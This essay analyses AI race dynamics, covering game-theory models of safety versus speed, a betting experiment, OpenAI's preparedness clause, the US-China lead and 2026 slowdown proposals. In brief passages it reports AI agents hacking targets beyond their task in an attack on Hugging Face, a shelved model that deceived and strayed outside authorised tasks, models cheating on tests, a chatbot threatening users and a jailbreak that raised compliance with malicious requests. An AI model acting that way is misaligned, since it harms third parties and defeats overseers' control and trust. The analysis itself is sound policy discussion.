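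All these teams choose their safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the two firms keep responding to each other, so seeing a rival's progress can help sustain restraint. Both may keep to the pace of safety research as long as each expects the other to start racing if it breaks away. But a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a delay, which it can use to build a lead. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if that delay is short enough. AI companies watch one another's releases month after month, so this model seems a better guide to disclosure than one with a single blind choice. The case for secrecy is strongest near a decisive finish, when firms have little time left to respond.

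Whether the firms in that model race also depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and the firms may race only because each expects the other to. The hazard includes only the danger to the firms' own profits, so a risk that is small for them but terrible for everyone else would not slow them.

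### How near is the prize?

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built their model in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* around time. Teams imitate the strategies that earn the most, so selection acts on ways of running a company, whereas Hendrycks was concerned with selection among AI systems. A safe team needs W rounds to reach supremacy in some field of AI and win a prize B. An unsafe team works v times as fast but has a probability p of losing its winnings in a disaster.

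If the prize is near, it outweighs everything earned along the way. Two safe teams then each earn B/2W per round, and two unsafe teams each earn v(1 − p)B/2W. The teams are collectively better off being safe if

p > 1 − 1/v.

But when a safe team meets an unsafe one, the unsafe team takes the whole prize and earns v(1 − p)B/W per round, while the safe team gets nothing. Averaged over both kinds of opponent, safety pays better only if

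p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of disaster is between them, teams would do better if all were safe, but imitation leads most of them to be unsafe. At a risk of 75%, unsafe teams made up 81% of the simulated population.

When the risk was the same but supremacy was a million rounds away, their share was between 13% and 20%. The income from each round then matters more than the prize, and a team can protect itself by starting safe and then copying its opponent's last move. That strategy is useless in a short race, because a single safe round against a faster rival may lose the prize. Han and colleagues conclude that announcing that human-level AI is imminent might make developers less careful.

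Below the 33% threshold, they describe unsafe development as the better collective outcome and warn against over-regulation. But unsafe development is better only for the developers, because in the model a disaster harms no one but the team that caused it. A government whose citizens would share the harm therefore can't rely on the threshold.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar game for money. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs for at least five rounds and chose Safe or Unsafe in each. Choosing Unsafe moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more right away. The player who got furthest won 100 points, but a winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group.

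The experiment confirmed neither of its pre-registered hypotheses. People in the 90% group were no more careful than those in the 60% group, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict how they played. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, as the paper's title suggests, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

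Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been safer without one. In the 10% group, mutual recklessness scored slightly better on average than mutual care, at about 61 points each against 59, so it was hardly a mistake. The finding about imitation is still useful because the models assume imitation. Language models may be poor substitutes for people in such studies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had them play the same game, extended to more than two companies, and found that they adopted more extreme policies than people did.

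### More rivals and less time

In the 2013 model, extra teams usually make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Below the critical number, giving each firm more resources can make the outcome safer, because some of the extra goes to safety.

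*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds the reverse in a different model, where extra players reduce recklessness and the danger comes from having at least two. The 2013 model can also produce this result. If teams know only their own capabilities, with μ = 6 and e = 0.5, moving from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and the best of five is rarely weak. A regulator who merges laboratories to reduce risk is therefore relying on one model over another, unless the merger leaves only one laboratory.

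In several recent models, a race reduces safety mainly through haste rather than through smaller safety budgets. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) fixes the rate at which two players learn about safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, fixes each laboratory's safety effort at 5% of its computing power and lets it choose how much to spend on capability research. In Gan's model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1% because safety research would have more time to work.

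Gan calculates that if every laboratory had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, five times as much as before, the racing risk would fall only to 53.6%. In this scenario, a company could fund safety generously and still lose most of the potential protection by going too fast. However, the 18 months and the 75% are illustrative inputs, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The comparison between budgets and time is therefore more informative than any of the probabilities.

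Gan also finds that the laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, because none could then get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. This is compatible with the 2013 result about information. A team that knows a rival is close has a reason to hurry, but it loses that reason if it also receives the rival's discoveries.

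### Pintos, war games and a clause at OpenAI

In their 2023 overview of AI risks, Hendrycks and his colleagues cite industrial disasters as evidence that real companies cut safety under competitive pressure. Ford, facing competition from imported cars, planned to develop the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out a new aircraft to compete with Airbus, with too little testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. At Bhopal in 1984, gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands after the operator had cut maintenance and training.

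The Boeing case fits the safety-cutting claim best, because there was a close rival, a deadline and a specific omission. Bhopal fits less well, since the plant's falling profits explain the cuts and a firm can lose money without being in a race. Hendrycks and his colleagues also selected all three cases because they were disasters. Measuring how much competition contributed would require comparing them with companies that faced rivals and stayed careful, and with monopolies that had accidents anyway. The AI example is more direct but rests on less evidence. As Microsoft prepared to compete in AI in 2023, an executive there wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. The company's search chatbot threatened users within weeks of its launch.

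Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that a country may accept a 10% chance of human extinction if the alternative is a 99% chance of losing a war. If racing gave the country even odds of victory, the gamble would make sense only with an enmity of at least 18.5%, meaning that defeat would be at least 18.5% as bad as extinction. Leaders in wartime may well believe that. The paper's writers also use the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, to show the danger of automatic retaliation. The story does show that danger, but it also shows that the Soviet Union had kept a person in the chain of command during an arms race.

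No real AI race has run to its end, so researchers have studied simulated ones. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies. According to the facilitators, teams playing companies generally ended up racing, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Deception was common even when players agreed to slow down. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, which casts doubt on the single winner assumed in the 2013 model.

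The game's designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risk and built it around a race, so it is unsurprising that players raced. The evidence also comes from the recollections of three facilitators, and there were no sessions with weaker competition for comparison. It shows that people readily behave this way when given the roles, and perhaps that a company's promises to governments are a poor guide to what it does.

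OpenAI, a leading developer, announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The company's later *Frontier Governance Framework* kept these rules as its foundation.

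The clause resembles the strategy of starting safe and copying the opponent, but it limits how far the copying may go. If "more protective" means more protective than the offending rival, two developers that both followed the rule could not drive each other's safeguards down, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. A careless third developer could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. OpenAI would also judge whether its own conditions were met. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership can approve or reject recommendations on safe deployment, subject to oversight by a board committee.

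The clause is good evidence that OpenAI foresaw pressure to lower its standards, but it doesn't show that the company has lowered them. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4, which is closer to what we would expect if developers in a race cut safety. But the new framework included automated tests, and a faster review might be just as thorough. To settle the matter, an outside auditor would need to know which tests OpenAI had dropped, and whether it did so because a rival was about to release a model.

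## Does pausing alone only cede ground?

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes the most detailed argument that the United States must not lose ground in AI. It describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and democracies set the rules for the technology. In the other, the two countries are about level, and the Chinese Communist Party uses its models for repression, hacking and military advantage. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out repression, and Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove that limit. It adds that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software vulnerabilities and combines them, the Party would have had first use of it.

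Anthropic was arguing for tighter chip controls, but in September 2026 American officials used similar reasoning to oppose a slowdown. President Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said there could be no moratorium because "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went furthest, saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*).

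A company can make the same argument about its competitors at home. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. He says that rival firms became much more interested in a responsible practice when recruits told them it was why they had chosen Anthropic. A company that pauses would lose some of this influence, though Amodei thinks companies that are not in front also have it, to a lesser degree. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company at the front also draws its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence.

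The full ceding claim, that a unilateral pause gives ground to less careful rivals and makes no one safer, needs four premises:

- Rivals would keep up their pace if the leader stopped.
- The leader's advantage is too small to cover a useful pause.
- Losing the lead is worse than the dangers of racing.
- No agreement could hold the rivals back too.

### How much followers copy

Anthropic's own paper gives a reason to doubt that Chinese laboratories would keep up their pace. It says they have stayed close partly by smuggling American chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and training models on the outputs of better ones, which is called distillation. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), cites Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges by three Chinese companies through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

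Followers can also learn from a release without copying any outputs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. It said little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals. If so, slowing down should also slow the leader's rivals.

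The effect would take time, however, because a follower three months behind still has three months of the leader's work to copy when the leader stops. If the leader pauses for six weeks and the follower keeps its usual pace, the lead falls to about seven weeks. If half of the follower's progress came from copying and that half stopped at once, the lead would fall only to about ten weeks. But there is no reason for the copying to stop at once, so a short pause would probably shorten the lead by nearly the length of the pause.

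Overtaking is harder than catching up, because a follower that has caught up has to make the next discoveries itself. Chinese laboratories would have to do so with far fewer chips. Anthropic cites a prediction that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A long American pause could still let China take the lead, but China's dependence on copying makes that less likely during a short one.

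None of this would much help an American company that paused alone. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI, Google and xAI would still have plenty of chips and researchers. Some of their models also cheat far more often than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's tests. The premise that rivals would keep going is therefore much stronger among American companies than between the United States and China.

### How large is the lead?

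On December 3, 2026, the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, as Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity, six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Neither figure measures the full gap between the United States and China. American companies have stronger models they have not released, while Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models closed, according to Anthropic.

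Officials who oppose a slowdown disagree about the size of the US lead. Johnson fears that China will overtake the United States, but Trump said the United States was "leading by a lot", as ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports. If Trump is right, the United States could delay somewhat without losing its lead.

The length of the delay depends on what people are asking for. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the cost of the safety laws that American politicians were then debating. These would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Alexander estimates that the testing would cost about $25 million, compared with $25 billion or more to train a model such as GPT-6.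 People at AI laboratories told him that delays and extra staff would bring the total to around 1% of training costs. He allows another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits.

Alexander estimates that America had about ten times as much computing power as China and that such rules would reduce the ratio to about 9.8. He equates the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If the lead shrinks in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio, the rules would shorten it by three to six days. Selling advanced chips to China would shorten it far more. In the scenario Alexander cites, sales would cut the advantage to about twofold, which on the same scale leaves a lead of roughly four to seven months.

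Raschka's three-month gap suggests that computing power has given America a smaller lead than Alexander thought. Losing three to six days is small even against a three-month lead, but that estimate does not cover the stricter proposals of late 2026. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That wait is nearly as long as the whole gap, although research could continue with older models in the meantime.

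A full pause would shorten the United States' lead by up to a month for every month it lasted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. A three-month lead would not cover a delay that long. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure through export controls could, which is a good reason for people who want a slowdown to support the controls. But the extra lead would make AI safer only if the United States was then willing to use it to slow down.

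### When the winner also loses

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questioned whether there was anything to win in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 *TIME* essay. One side can come out ahead in an ordinary arms race, she argued, but in this one the winner may be the AI itself. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but one of them considers sprinting because he thinks Bob might, and that he would do it more carefully than Bob.

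A small model shows when her argument works. Suppose two countries each choose to race or hold back. Without any risk of disaster, racing alone is worth 4 to a country, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and being left behind 1. Now suppose each racing country has an independent probability q of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − q), being left behind 1 − q, and mutual racing 2(1 − q)². The table gives one country's payoff when q is zero and when it is 40%.

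| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | No risk: 3; 40% risk: 3 | No risk: 1; 40% risk: 0.6 |
| **Country races** | No risk: 4; 40% risk: 2.4 | No risk: 2; 40% risk: 0.72 |

With no risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Once the risk q passes 25%, holding back is better if the rival also holds back. At 40%, for example, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 by holding back and 2.4 by racing, while a country whose rival races gets 0.6 by holding back and 0.72 by racing. Above 50%, a second racer adds so much danger that holding back is better even if the rival races, and the claim that pausing alone only cedes ground is then false.

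Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that superpowers considering a race to superintelligence face the middle case, which they call a trust dilemma. People want to win this race because they expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. If they are right, that same power makes the race dangerous. A country that was losing might attack before its rival finished, the winner might lose control of the system, or the few people who controlled it might undermine democracy at home.

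Bessent's remark amounts to setting the payoff for being left behind to zero, which corresponds to full enmity in the 2013 race model. Racing against a racing rival is then better at any risk below 100%. Trump rejects an earlier step in the argument by calling the danger a hoax, which puts q near zero. The rival's beliefs also matter, and Alexander thinks Chinese leaders mostly do not believe in superintelligence. A government that put the risk at 10% would race even if the other side held back, because its payoff would be 3.6 from racing and 3 from holding back. Against such a rival, the United States might put the risk at 40% and still do better by racing than by holding back alone.

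Arbel and Tokson instead doubt that the lead is worth much. They see no point at which the race ends, and say the only lasting way to win a military AI race would be to conquer or permanently disable the other country. In the market, users switch easily between models. Leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, while AI research spreads through papers, products and hiring.

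The best objection is recursive self-improvement, which could turn a small lead into a large one. Arbel and Tokson thought its returns would probably diminish. Four months later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. That makes their doubt harder to defend, but Raschka's figure suggests that the leaders had not pulled far ahead of their followers by December, at least in their released models.

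Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line, and Arbel and Tokson agree that an American lead has some value. They differ over how much worse the world would be if China led. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that Chinese models were easier to misuse, but we can infer less from it about whether Chinese developers would lose control of a superintelligent system, the danger Grace had in mind.

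### The attempt to slow down together

In a trust dilemma, both sides would gain more from a believable agreement than from winning. People in the industry began asking for such an agreement in July 2026, in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) reported in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* that by mid-September more than 1,000 AI researchers had signed a statement supporting a coordinated slowdown.

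Amodei joined them on September 12. He wrote that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not deceive people or carry out attacks in any significant way, so he compared studying them for alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. This objection to pausing too early would apply even to a developer with no rivals.

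Two things changed his mind. One was the acceleration since the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents hacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the internet. Amodei still opposed halting development, and proposed three steps:

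1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its promises. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

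Only the first step requires a company to act alone, and it slows the company only slightly. Martin notes that within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, agreed that the industry should slow down. But supporting a coordinated slowdown commits a company to nothing until the others act. Martin also points to financial pressure, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell that week.

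David Sacks, a Trump adviser, told the AI companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. He added that they faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. This is a fair challenge to the claim that pausing alone only cedes ground, because a company that avoids such a disaster by waiting gains something even if its rivals rush ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

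The proposal met little enthusiasm abroad. Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). China's suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants to keep the export controls while negotiating, and Anthropic had argued in May that talks go best when America has a large advantage. Such an advantage may help the United States bargain, but it also gives China reason to fear an agreement that would keep it behind.

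The two governments have since found it easier to exchange information about AI than to discuss slowing its development. In September the United States proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security, Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent*. Days later, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump ruled out slowing AI down. In November Bessent described a dialogue that covered testing models and communicating after serious incidents but included no commitment to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

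In the United States, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29. In December, six of them agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors could one day check whether companies were keeping to a speed limit, but nobody has agreed on one yet. The premise that agreement is impossible is therefore too strong, although anyone who predicted in September that the governments would not agree to slow down has been right so far.

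### Holding back alone

In a small real case that autumn, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters covered the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. In November OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which soon had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests.

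OpenAI held back a model without losing its place at the frontier, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that pausing alone cedes ground. But this was hardly a pause, because OpenAI withheld one release for a month or two and kept developing its next model. It may also have had commercial reasons for the delay, since customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Rival companies had called for a slowdown about two weeks before the decision, so they may have been less eager than usual to exploit a delay. Nobody knows how many customers OpenAI lost, or what its competitors would have done if it had stopped for a year.

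Anthropic then postponed the first stage of training its next models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

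Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, between a sixth and a quarter of the time Amodei recommends. Reuters attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the need to keep pace. We would expect this if the claim about ceding ground were partly true. A company would accept some delay alone but leave the rest until its rivals had to accept it too.
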